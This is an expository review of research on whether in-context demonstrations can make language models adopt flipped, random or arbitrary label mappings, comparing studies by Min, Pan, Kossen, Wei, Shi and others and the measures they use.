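# Does In-Context Learning Rewrite Learned Label Mappings or Only Reweight Them?

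## What would it mean for a prompt to rewrite a learned label mapping?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The term spread with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on translation, question answering and other language tasks, often with ten to a hundred worked examples before each new case. Each worked example, an input paired with its label, is called a demonstration, and the new case at the end of the prompt is called the query.

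In a classification task, the demonstrations display a label mapping, a rule for which label goes with which kind of input, such as "positive" with favourable film reviews and "negative" with hostile ones. The model usually has such a mapping already, because during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, it learned how people use those words. The two mappings ordinarily agree, so the answer doesn't show which one produced it. Researchers make them conflict, most directly by swapping the labels in the demonstrations, to find out whether a prompt can put a new mapping in place or can only change how much the old one counts. Brown and colleagues left a form of this question open, explaining in a footnote that their terms were meant to stay "agnostic" on whether a model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from training.

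### One prompt, four sets of labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) contains a short example prompt. It has two demonstrations, "Subpar acting." labeled Negative and "Beautiful film." labeled Positive, followed by the query "Amazing." We can change the labels while keeping the three texts fixed.

| Labels | "Subpar acting." | "Beautiful film." | Label for "Amazing." under the demonstrated mapping |
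|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Flipped | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | bar |
| Random | a coin toss | another coin toss | none |

With default labels, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the demonstrations, the ordinary meaning of "positive", or both. Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict that meaning. With arbitrary labels, a model that answers correctly must have got the pairing from the prompt, since nothing in pretraining ties "foo" to bad acting. Random labels show the model what the inputs look like and which answers are available, but no consistent rule connects the two.

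Two demonstrations are too few for the random condition. A pair of coin tosses reproduces the default labels a quarter of the time and the flipped labels another quarter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used sixteen demonstrations, and at that length a two-label prompt lands exactly on one mapping or the other about once in 33,000 draws. (They found that random labels cost most models no more than five percentage points, which began a dispute over whether demonstrated labels matter at all.)

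Random and flipped labels both put wrong labels in the prompt, but they differ in which answer counts as correct. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that an experimenter who randomises labels still expects the original answer, whereas one who flips them expects the model to infer the new relationship. Two labels can be flipped in only one way, but with three the experimenter has to choose a rearrangement. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) rotates the labels of a reasoning task, so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment".

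### From next-token probabilities to log-odds

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens. To use the model as a classifier, the experimenter takes the probabilities of the label words at the point where the label should appear, rescales them to add up to one, and predicts the label with the highest one. The probability of a candidate label *y* for a query *x* is P(*y* | *x*) when the prompt has no demonstrations, and P(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*) when it has *k* of them.

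The semantic prior is the model's tendency, from pretraining, to use a label word according to its ordinary meaning. Researchers usually measure it with zero-shot predictions, which the model makes without demonstrations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, use the phrase "pre-training preference" for the zero-shot predictions themselves. These predictions are an imperfect measure of the prior because models also favour words that are common in text generally, or that came last in the prompt, regardless of meaning. When Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing." with the empty query "N/A", GPT-3 still gave Positive a probability of about 62%.

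For comparing the pull of the prior with the pull of the demonstrations, probabilities are an awkward scale, because they bunch up near zero and one. Most researchers who look closely therefore turn to some logarithmic measure. The log-odds, or margin, of two labels is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

log-odds = ln [ P(Positive) / P(Negative) ]

The margin is measured in nats. At zero, the model is evenly split between the two labels, and a change of sign means that its preferred label has changed. Gao and Gao (2026) also report margins in nats in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, and note that a margin of 2 makes one label about seven times as probable as the other. Raising a label's probability from 0.50 to 0.54 takes 0.16 nats, but the same four-point increase from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about 1.65, ten times as much.

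### What can change when the weights do not

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot rewrite a label mapping the way further training could. If we remove the flipped demonstrations and ask about "Amazing." again, the model gives its old answer. "Rewriting" can only mean that the model uses a new mapping in its computation while processing that prompt.

A mathematical result seems to blur this distinction. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block (the repeated unit of these networks) gives the same output with some context in the prompt as it would without that context but with slightly altered weights. It also gives the formula for the smallest alteration that does this. The altered weights are a mathematical equivalent that no machine ever computes, as the paper makes clear. Their existence can't settle whether a prompt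 rewrites a label mapping, because the equivalence holds for any prompt, including one with random labels, and for any weights, even those of an untrained network. Whether the change amounts to a new label mapping depends on how the model then labels queries, which has to be measured.

### Direction, completeness, generality

Three tests bring out most of what is at stake.

A prompt reverses the direction of a learned label mapping if it reverses the model's preferred label. For example, after demonstrations with flipped labels, the model would be more likely to label "Amazing." negative than positive.

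By a stricter standard, the rewrite is complete only if the model becomes as accurate and as confident under the new mapping as it was with the default labels. A fair comparison uses the same number of demonstrations for both mappings, and enough of them. Kossen and colleagues describe an idealised learner that arrives at the true relationship once it has sufficient data, regardless of its initial preference. A shortfall after four demonstrations is therefore unsurprising, but one that stops shrinking as more are added would suggest that the rewrite is incomplete.

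Generality is about whether the model can learn any consistent mapping or only some. Flipping labels is a narrow test of this because it keeps the old categories and swaps their names. A model could do that with a single learned operation, "give the opposite answer", and fail at all other new mappings. Four topic labels can be rearranged in 23 ways besides the default, and other mappings divide the inputs into categories that have no name.

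Suppose a model always answers with one of two labels and, with default labels, is 90% accurate on a test set of film reviews, half good and half bad. We then flip the labels in the demonstrations but leave the test set's labels unchanged.

| Accuracy against the true labels | Accuracy against the flipped labels | What has happened to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Intact |
| 50% | 50% | Removed |
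| 30% | 70% | Overridden in part |
| 10% | 90% | Reversed completely, as far as accuracy goes |

Complete reversal gives 10% accuracy rather than zero because the model misjudged one review in ten to begin with, and swapping the labels doesn't correct those misjudgements. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) do the same calculation in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* for a model that starts at 80% and should end at 20%. They also drew the distinction in the middle of the table between losing a prior and overriding it. A model whose accuracy falls to chance has lost its prior, or at least the benefit of it, but it has overridden the prior only if its accuracy falls clearly below chance, meaning that it followed the flipped mapping more often than chance would predict.

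Krishna Kumar's results include a case of removal. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on short film reviews with eight default demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With the flipped ones, it stopped following the labels' ordinary meaning but hardly began to follow the new rule. The same paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that figure is uninformative because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible.

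Papers score flipped-label experiments differently, and a reader who misses this will get the results backwards. Wei and colleagues score against the true labels, so low accuracy means the model followed the demonstrations. High accuracy means this in Kossen and colleagues and in Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, because both score against the flipped labels. Subtracting one score from 100 gives the other only if every answer is one of the two labels, and small models sometimes give other answers.

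### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two models both end at 10% accuracy, and both gave their answers a probability of 0.95 under default labels. With flipped labels, the first still gives its answers 0.95, but the second gives them 0.6. Their accuracy is the same because it depends only on which label has the higher probability. In log-odds, the first model favours the new mapping by 2.94 nats and the second by 0.41. Both models pass the test of direction, but only the first passes the test of completeness.

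Gao and Gao express the gap by writing the same prompt once with default labels and once with flipped labels, and each time measuring the margin in favour of the label the demonstrations support. Half the sum of the two margins is R, the part that follows the demonstrations. Half the difference is P, the part that follows word meaning. For the first model, R is 2.94 and P is zero. For the second, R is about 1.67 and P about 1.27. Direction reverses when R is larger than P, and reversal is complete, on this scale, when P is zero. The split alone does not show that R and P correspond to separate processes, which would require evidence from inside the network. Any two numbers have a half-sum and a half-difference, and a model that had fully adopted the new mapping but applied it with less certainty would also have a positive P.

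A figure of 50% is even harder to interpret. The model may be undecided on every review, answer "positive" to all of them, or confidently follow the old mapping on half and the new one on the rest. It may even have ranked the reviews correctly under the new mapping but set the cut-off for "positive" in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with default labels. One prompt made GPT-3 call far too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%, so the model could already tell the reviews apart.

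Low accuracy can mislead too, because a model can score zero without having reversed its label mapping. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight demonstrations all labeled "cat" and then asked about dogs. Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with a balanced prompt, got none of the dogs right. It was repeating the only label in the prompt and would have called cats "cat" as well. Balanced demonstrations and balanced queries guard against mistaking this repetition for a reversal.

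### What the two views expect

On the rewriting view, the model learns a mapping from consistent demonstrations and applies it regardless of what the label words meant before. If so, the preferred label should reverse, and performance should approach its default level as demonstrations accumulate. The same should hold for any consistent mapping whose categories the model can tell apart. On the reweighting view, the mappings come from pretraining and the demonstrations shift the balance among them. The prior should then weaken under contrary evidence, but word meaning should still affect the model's confidence even where its answers have changed, and the model should fail on mappings too far from any that pretraining supplied. Krishna Kumar describes much the same contrast under the names "task learning" and "prior refinement".

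A reversal of the model's labels is compatible with both rewriting and some versions of reweighting. The strict version of reweighting, in which demonstrations only sharpen what is already there, would be wrong if flipped labels took a model's accuracy on the original labels well below chance. A looser version allows this result, because strong enough evidence in the prompt can outweigh the prior and change the preferred label while the prior remains. The formal theories don't fit neatly into either view. In a Bayesian account such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), demonstrations are evidence added to a prior belief, which sounds like reweighting, but enough evidence can reverse the belief. Accounts in which the network runs a learning algorithm are closer to rewriting, though a learning algorithm may also start from a strong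 bias.

So the views differ mainly over completeness and generality, and even there the distinction is not sharp. If a model learned a very large number of mappings in pretraining, including "the opposite of the usual label", then selecting one of them will look like learning a new one as long as experimenters test only mappings the model already has.

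## Do models use the labels they are shown, or only recognise the task?

A prompt can change a label mapping only if the model's answers depend on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. Min and colleagues' 2022 results with sixteen randomly labelled demonstrations suggested that this pairing had little effect.

The experiments used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3, and counted them as twelve because each was queried in two ways. In the direct method, the model predicts the label from the input. In the channel method, it computes how probable the input text would be after each label, and the experimenter picks the label that makes the text most probable. The tests covered 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but limited resources restricted the two largest models to six of these 26. Random labels lowered performance by an average of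 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstration texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus, three of the four set-ups lost between 3 and 16 points. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. When the prompt no longer paired inputs with labels, demonstrations helped little or not at all. Demonstrations seemed to help by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were available and how to set them out, while the mapping itself came from pretraining.

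Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning is strictly defined as picking up the pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations. They wrote that the models do learn if learning includes adapting to the texts, the labels and the format. The strict reading was still influential. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) derived a mathematical account in which in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, and noted that recent experiments agreed.

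Some of the 2022 results do not fit the conclusion well. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Several models under the direct method did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so replacing those labels could not lower their scores much. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks in demonstration format, had the smallest losses, under one point. Min and colleagues suspected that this training had taught it to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels.

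### Sensitivity, dataset by dataset

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected above all to the averaging. They went through 17 classification datasets one at a time with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), varied the share *s* of demonstrations with correct labels, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁*s*

The slope β₁ is their measure of label sensitivity. Across all datasets combined, it was 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX. GPT-J's line rises from about 29% accuracy with every label wrong to 60% with every label right. Random labels are right half the time on a two-label task, so the line implies that replacing correct labels with random ones lowers accuracy by about 15 points, compared with the mean loss of 2.6 points that Min and colleagues had reported.

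The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for hate speech. Slopes under 0.1 came from datasets that the models could hardly do. An average over these datasets therefore mixes tasks where labels don't matter with tasks where nothing in the prompt helps.

A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, gives the share of the benefit from demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

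ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

If a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 70% with correctly labelled ones and 65% with randomly labelled ones, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. This ratio varied widely between datasets.

The slope is imperfect evidence about random labels. On a two-label task, a prompt with fewer than half its labels correct supports the flipped mapping, so the fitted line combines the effect of noise with the effect of contrary evidence. Min and colleagues raised a related objection to an early version of the reply, which had estimated the random-label score by interpolating from reversed labels. Unequal classes also affect the slope. If most of the demonstrations are labelled "not hateful", corrupting the labels changes how often each label appears, and models tend to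 repeat frequent labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that balancing the demonstrations lowered the slope on the unbalanced datasets, but only to 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Yoo and colleagues found lower sensitivity when the prompt described the task in more detail and when they used the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for their headline comparison. They also tried arbitrary labels (letters, numbers or unrelated words). On eight datasets, models did better with these than with the real label names assigned at random, so they must have learned something from how inputs and labels were paired.

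### Recognition and learning as two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both sides had measured something real. They call one ability task recognition: the model works out from the demonstrations which familiar task this is, then applies what it knows from pretraining. By their definition, recognition uses the inputs and the labels but not the information about which label belongs to which input. Swapping labels between demonstrations should then make no difference. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper, later tied the two to different attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the prompt.)

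To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues tested models on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. Random labels were meant to allow only recognition, arbitrary labels (mostly numbers) were meant to require learning, and correct labels allowed both. Because a number can carry meaning from pretraining ("0" tends to suggest a negative label), they randomly reassigned numbers to classes for every prompt. The models were GPT-3 in sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion, and OPT, an older Meta family, from 350 million to 66 billion.

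With random labels, the average score stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations increased from 8 to 32. The smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about ten points with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model by about five. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones kept improving as demonstrations were added. With sixteen demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones, though LLaMA-65B did not. The improvement was steeper for sentiment than for natural language inference, the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

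These trends explain much of the earlier dispute. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues also found little difference in accuracy between correct and random labels for models in that range given few demonstrations, but the difference grew with larger models and more demonstrations.

The conditions don't isolate the two abilities as cleanly as their names suggest. More demonstrations could raise the random-label score by helping a model recognise the task, but could also lower it by making the model respond more to the misleading pairs. The score could therefore stay flat even if both effects occur. The arbitrary-label prompts also left out wording such as "The sentiment is", so they gave small models neither a task description nor meaningful labels. The idea that only large models learn arbitrary labels has since needed correction,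 because Gao and Gao studied this ability in three models with just 3 to 4 billion weights.

Pan and colleagues conceded that what they call task learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition. A model shown negative reviews labelled 0 and positive reviews labelled 1 could recognise the familiar task of sentiment classification and learn only the new names for the two classes.

### What accuracy had hidden

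Kossen and colleagues repeated the randomisation test with a finer measure, the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, averaged over queries. They tracked it from zero demonstrations up to the model's input limit, over 500 random draws of demonstrations. This took little compute because a language model predicts every token of its prompt, so one pass through a long prompt yields a prediction for each demonstration's label, based on all the demonstrations before it.

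The table gives the average loss in log-likelihood from random labels at the longest prompts, for three of their nine tasks.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Financial news | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

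A loss of 0.51 multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by about 0.60, and a loss of 0.80 multiplies it by about 0.45. Going from complete certainty to an even split would be a loss of 0.69 with two labels and 1.39 with the four topics of AG News, so LLaMA-2-70B's loss on film reviews was a large part of the possible drop. Across the nine tasks, when a model beat guessing with correct labels, it almost always did significantly worse with random ones.

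Kossen and colleagues give four reasons the earlier study missed this. The most important is that that study looked only at scores based on the top label, which don't change when a model gives the same answer with less confidence. On film reviews, some of the Falcon models had lower likelihoods but little change in accuracy. LLaMA models more often lost accuracy too, sometimes falling close to chance.

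Another reason is prompt length. Random labels do more damage as demonstrations accumulate, and the main tests stopped at 16. Min and colleagues went up to 32 in a side experiment and found that the gap between correct and random labels was still small. But for classification they used MetaICL, the model they suspected of ignoring the pairing between inputs and labels, and they used GPT-J only for multiple choice.

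The other two reasons are that GPT-3 was the only model tested with more than 20 billion weights, and that some scores may have been too close to the level of guessing to fall. The evidence on size is mixed. On film reviews the loss rises only from 0.42 to 0.51 between the smallest and largest LLaMA-2 models, and on financial news it is 0.57 for both. Size makes a clearer difference on tasks such as natural language inference, where the smaller models struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels.

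Kossen and colleagues also dispute Pan and colleagues' description of the gap in small models as insignificant, because they found one in the probabilities their models gave. But their smallest models had seven billion weights, so their criticism doesn't apply to the 350-million-weight models at the bottom of Pan and colleagues' range. The two studies agree that models can recognise the task. In some small Falcon models, demonstrations with random labels made the correct answer more likely than no demonstrations did, though correct labels raised its likelihood further.

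### Tests on newer models

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. In 2026, Liu reran the random-label condition on models that included Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B, using eight demonstrations and four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish). Accuracy was between 78% and 92% with balanced correct labels and between 45% and 73% with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3.2-1B lost only five points, but the older Pythia-1B lost 32. In Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the correct label fell from 0.82 to 0.31. These figures don't support the claim, repeated at the start of Liu's paper, that random labels barely hurt performance.

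Wrong pairing may not be the only cause, though. When Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrated labels, accuracy on dogs dropped to between 1% and 46%, because models seldom choose a label they haven't just seen. If a prompt's eight labels are drawn independently from four options, the right one will be missing from about one prompt in ten.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares two sets of labels with the same error rate in much longer prompts. One set came from a model's own attempt at the task, and the other consisted of correct labels with random errors added. Llama models did substantially better with the first set every time, so performance depends on more than the number of wrong labels. The paper suggests that the models' own labels fit their existing understanding of the task. If so, errors that agree with the prior do less harm than random errors that contradict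 it.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified political texts, using the examples most similar to each query as demonstrations. When they kept the demonstration texts fixed but swapped two of the labels, such as "protest" and "rally", the predictions moved towards the substituted labels. A model can do this without learning a general rule, by copying the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. In the two tasks where similar demonstrations helped most, a vote among their labels, without a language model, reproduced 74% to 93% of the improvement.

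### Why random labels leave the question open

This evidence rules out the claim that models ignore how inputs are paired with labels. It doesn't show whether models can replace an old mapping with a new one, because random labels contain no new mapping.

A model could stay accurate when shown random labels whether it can learn any mapping from its prompt or only reweight old ones. On a two-label task, sixteen random labels will on average agree with the default mapping eight times and with the flipped mapping eight times. Fewer than one prompt in 25 will have twelve or more labels that match the flipped mapping. With nothing consistent to learn, a model that could learn any mapping could reasonably fall back on what the label words ordinarily mean and stay accurate. A model that could only reweight old mappings would also stay accurate, provided its prior was strong.

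A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. On the reweighting view, labels that contradict the prior half the time should weaken it, making the model's predictions less confident even though it has learned nothing new. On the rewriting view, a good learner might infer that the labels are random and answer at random too, a possibility that Kossen and colleagues raise for capable models.

Arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1" test whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but they have no strong earlier mapping to displace. Testing the two views against each other requires flipped labels. Min and colleagues ran a similar test in a side experiment where every label was wrong, which is the same as flipping the labels on a two-label task. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification, while GPT-J's score fell by nearly ten points.

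## When labels are flipped, how far do predictions follow, and does model size decide it?

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known flipped-label test in 2023, on five model families from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that only large models can override their semantic priors. Later experiments support a weaker link with size.

### From 90% to 22.5%

The test used six datasets with two labels each: film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, pairs of questions that may be duplicates, textual entailment, financial news and hate speech. Wei and colleagues left entailment out of the PaLM runs because its prompts were too long. For each of the 100 test items in a dataset, they drew 32 new demonstrations, 16 per class. The prompts marked each text as an input and each label as an output, without describing the task.

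They then flipped a growing share of the demonstrated labels, from none to all, and scored every answer against the true labels. With 50% flipped, the labels are random, and with 100% flipped, they are consistent again but with the mapping reversed.

When the labels in the prompt were flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance, so they stopped following the mapping they had learned in training but didn't adopt the flipped one. The accuracy of small models in the other families changed little, and often stayed at or above 50% even when every label in the prompt was wrong.

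A score of 22.5% shows clear override, but complete reversal would have given 9.7%. text-davinci-002's accuracy fell by 67.8 points, about 84% of the 80.6-point fall that complete reversal would require. With some 600 test answers behind each score, sampling error is only three or four points, too small to explain the remaining 12.8. The score is an average over six datasets, so it could combine complete reversal on some with partial reversal on others. More demonstrations might also have narrowed the gap, although Kossen and colleagues found that the gains from adding demonstrations level off.

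### Which models count as large

Wei and colleagues call override an emergent ability, meaning that it appears only once models reach a certain size. Their evidence for such a threshold is weaker than their evidence for override itself. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the paper assumes how they rank by size. It also classes every GPT-3 model as "small", including the one with 175 billion weights, because they all behaved alike. Grouping models by behaviour guarantees that only the "large" ones override. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) had the same training data and procedure.

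GPT-3 may also have failed to follow flipped labels because it couldn't do some of the tasks in the first place. On the duplicate-question and entailment datasets, its largest version did no better than guessing even with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. A model that can't tell duplicate questions from different ones has no classification to reverse, so it will score about 50% whatever the labels. These two datasets therefore pull GPT-3's average towards 50% whether none or all of the labels are flipped, for reasons that have little to do with its prior.

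Results on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences also suggest that there is no fixed size threshold. Accuracy on this dataset fell in every model of every family, including the smallest, and Wei and colleagues couldn't explain why. The labels "subjective" and "objective" may be less closely connected with the sentences they describe than "positive" and "negative" are with film reviews. A weaker prior would need less evidence to overturn it, so a small model might be able to follow flipped labels here even though it can't with sentiment.

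The comparison with arbitrary labels is more informative about what small models lack. On film reviews, the mid-sized text-curie-001 scored 94% when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Its agreement with flipped labels was 74 points lower, the largest such gap in the study. The model could learn from the prompt which label went with which kind of review, but it failed when this conflicted with what the label words already meant.

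If following flipped labels required only the ability to learn a mapping from examples, text-curie-001 should have done it. The outcome seems to depend on the strength of the demonstrations relative to the model's prior, and size could affect either. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, strengthens the prior's relative influence. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models never fell below the accuracy of random guessing when labels were flipped. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restored some of the lost ability to follow flipped labels.

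### Do larger models take in more noise?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the experiment on open Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used five two-label datasets, with 1,000 test prompts for each and five random seeds, but only 16 demonstrations in all, half as many as Wei and colleagues. The pattern was similar for both the base and chat versions. As the share of flipped labels rose, small models' accuracy stayed fairly level and seldom fell below chance, while large models lost much more accuracy.

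Shi and colleagues describe the result less favourably. They argue that a small model relies mainly on the most important features of its input, while a large one uses more features, including irrelevant ones, which makes its predictions easier to disrupt. They prove versions of this for two very simple transformers.

In one of them, the label is a number, a weighted sum of the input's features, and the network has to predict it for a new input after seeing *M* examples. The measure of model size is *r*, the number of independent directions in the input that the attention layer can use. The best network of size *r* keeps the *r* directions along which inputs vary most and ignores the others. Suppose that the labels depend only on those *r* directions, and that each demonstrated label also contains a random error with variance σ². A larger network of size *r*′ then has a higher expected squared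 error. If the pretraining prompts were long, the difference is approximately

extra error ≈ ((*r*′ − *r*) / *M*) × (*S* + σ²)

where *S* is the variance of the true labels. With 16 examples, four unnecessary directions, and *S* and σ² both equal to 1, the extra error is 0.5, half the variance of what the network is trying to predict. Doubling the number of examples halves it. If the labels do depend on the additional directions, the larger network also gains something by covering them, so the theory describes a trade-off rather than a general defect of large models.

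The other network has to determine whether two hidden yes-or-no features of an input agree. Its size is its number of attention heads. Suppose 4 of 64 features are important, and a small network covers only those 4 while a large one covers all 64. By the paper's formula, the small network then takes in 3/7 as much irrelevant variation as the large one.

This may explain why larger models lose more accuracy when some labels are wrong, but it doesn't explain what happens when all of them are. Shi and colleagues treat a rising share of flipped labels as rising noise, which is accurate up to 50%. Beyond that, the labels become more consistent, and at 100% they contain no noise.

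In the paper's own equations, whether the prediction follows a complete reversal of the labels does not depend on model size, whereas in real language models it does. In the weighted-sum network, each demonstration contributes its label multiplied by a measure of how its input relates to the query, so changing the sign of every label changes only the sign of the prediction. In the network that compares two features, the optimal neurons come in pairs with opposite weights. Changing the sign of every label swaps the members of each pair, which leaves the prediction the same. Neither network has a prior that enough contrary evidence can outweigh, which is what the flipped-label experiment tests.

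Shi and colleagues also measured attention in two real models, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. They added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and, over 100 prompts, compared how strongly the label was linked to the review and to the added sentence in the final layer. The 13B model attended mainly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both. This agrees with the idea that larger models cover more of the input. But the study compared only two models at one layer, and it doesn't establish that attention to irrelevant text makes a model follow flipped labels.

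### A skill or a susceptibility?

Wei and colleagues describe much the same curve as Shi and colleagues, but they write of an "ability" to override priors where Shi and colleagues write of models "easily distracted" by noise. Which description is better depends on how selectively the models follow flipped labels. If a quarter of 32 labels are wrong, the demonstrations still favour the default mapping by 24 to 8. A good learner should keep that mapping and reverse its answers only when most of the labels are flipped. A model that copies the label of some similar demonstration should lose accuracy in proportion to the number of wrong labels. If both start at 90% accuracy, flipping a quarter of the labels would leave the good learner near 90% and the copier near 70%. Flipping all of them could leave both at 10%, so accuracy at that point can't distinguish the two.

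Liu's experiments with identical labels seem to favour susceptibility. When every demonstration carried the wrong label, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights fell to 12% accuracy or less on the missing class. Among three of these models compared on four tasks, Qwen3-8B lost the most accuracy, between 93 and 100 points, against 64 to 96 for Pythia-1B. The paper presents this as stronger fixation in larger models, but both models ended close to zero, and Qwen3-8B lost more largely because it had started out more accurate. Qwen3-8B also responded to a single contrary example, getting 42% of the dogs right when seven demonstrations were labelled "cat" and one was labelled "dog".

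*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models were less likely to abandon a correct factual answer after a misleading prompt, on both easy and hard questions. When two of these models were compared after the misleading prompt, the larger one had the higher margin for the correct answer in 94% of comparisons. Among base models, the rate of changed answers hardly varied with size, but the larger model still had the higher margin in 81% of comparisons. A false suggestion isn't the same as a set of labelled examples, so these findings don't refute the distraction theory. But they make it hard to explain large models' response to flipped labels as a general tendency to yield to misleading input.

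Large models also do better with arbitrary labels, so the simpler explanation is that they make more use of the pairing between inputs and labels. This helps when the person who wrote the prompt wants the new mapping, but hurts when the examples contain mistakes.

### A rate that can only be zero

The models in these experiments are old, and the largest were never available to run independently. In November 2025 Krishna Kumar tested eight small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. Each saw one, two, four or eight demonstrations from each of eight datasets. Krishna Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels, chiefly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition.

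The paper's introduction describes this rate as the share of predictions that are correct under the flipped mapping, which would be a sensible measure. The formula is different:

override rate = P(answer = true label **and** answer = flipped label)

No answer can be both, so a model would score zero whether it reversed every label, ignored the demonstrations or answered at random. If we use the definition in words instead, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an override rate of 52.6% on short film reviews.

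The paper's other measures are sound. The table gives them for the same model with eight demonstrations, as percentages of the answers that Krishna Kumar could match to a label. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the previous two.

| Dataset | Accuracy with default labels | With flipped labels: true label | With flipped labels: flipped label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
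| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On the five datasets with two labels, the two flipped-label figures must add up to 100. On the long film reviews, as on the short ones, the prior is lost but not clearly overridden.

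On the other datasets, the model's predictions shifted less. On duplicate questions it gave the true label 71.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% without demonstrations, so even flipped demonstrations made it much more accurate, presumably by showing it what the task was. On MNLI, one of the two inference datasets, its accuracy fell by about 19 points, but only 27.0% of its answers matched the rotated label. It had made errors on 22.4% of the items with default labels, so even if all those errors had matched the rotated label, at least 4.6 points of the 27.0 must be new. On news topics, where the labels rotate through a cycle of four, the largest group of answers other than the true label followed neither mapping, so the demonstrations weakened the old mapping without replacing it with the intended one.

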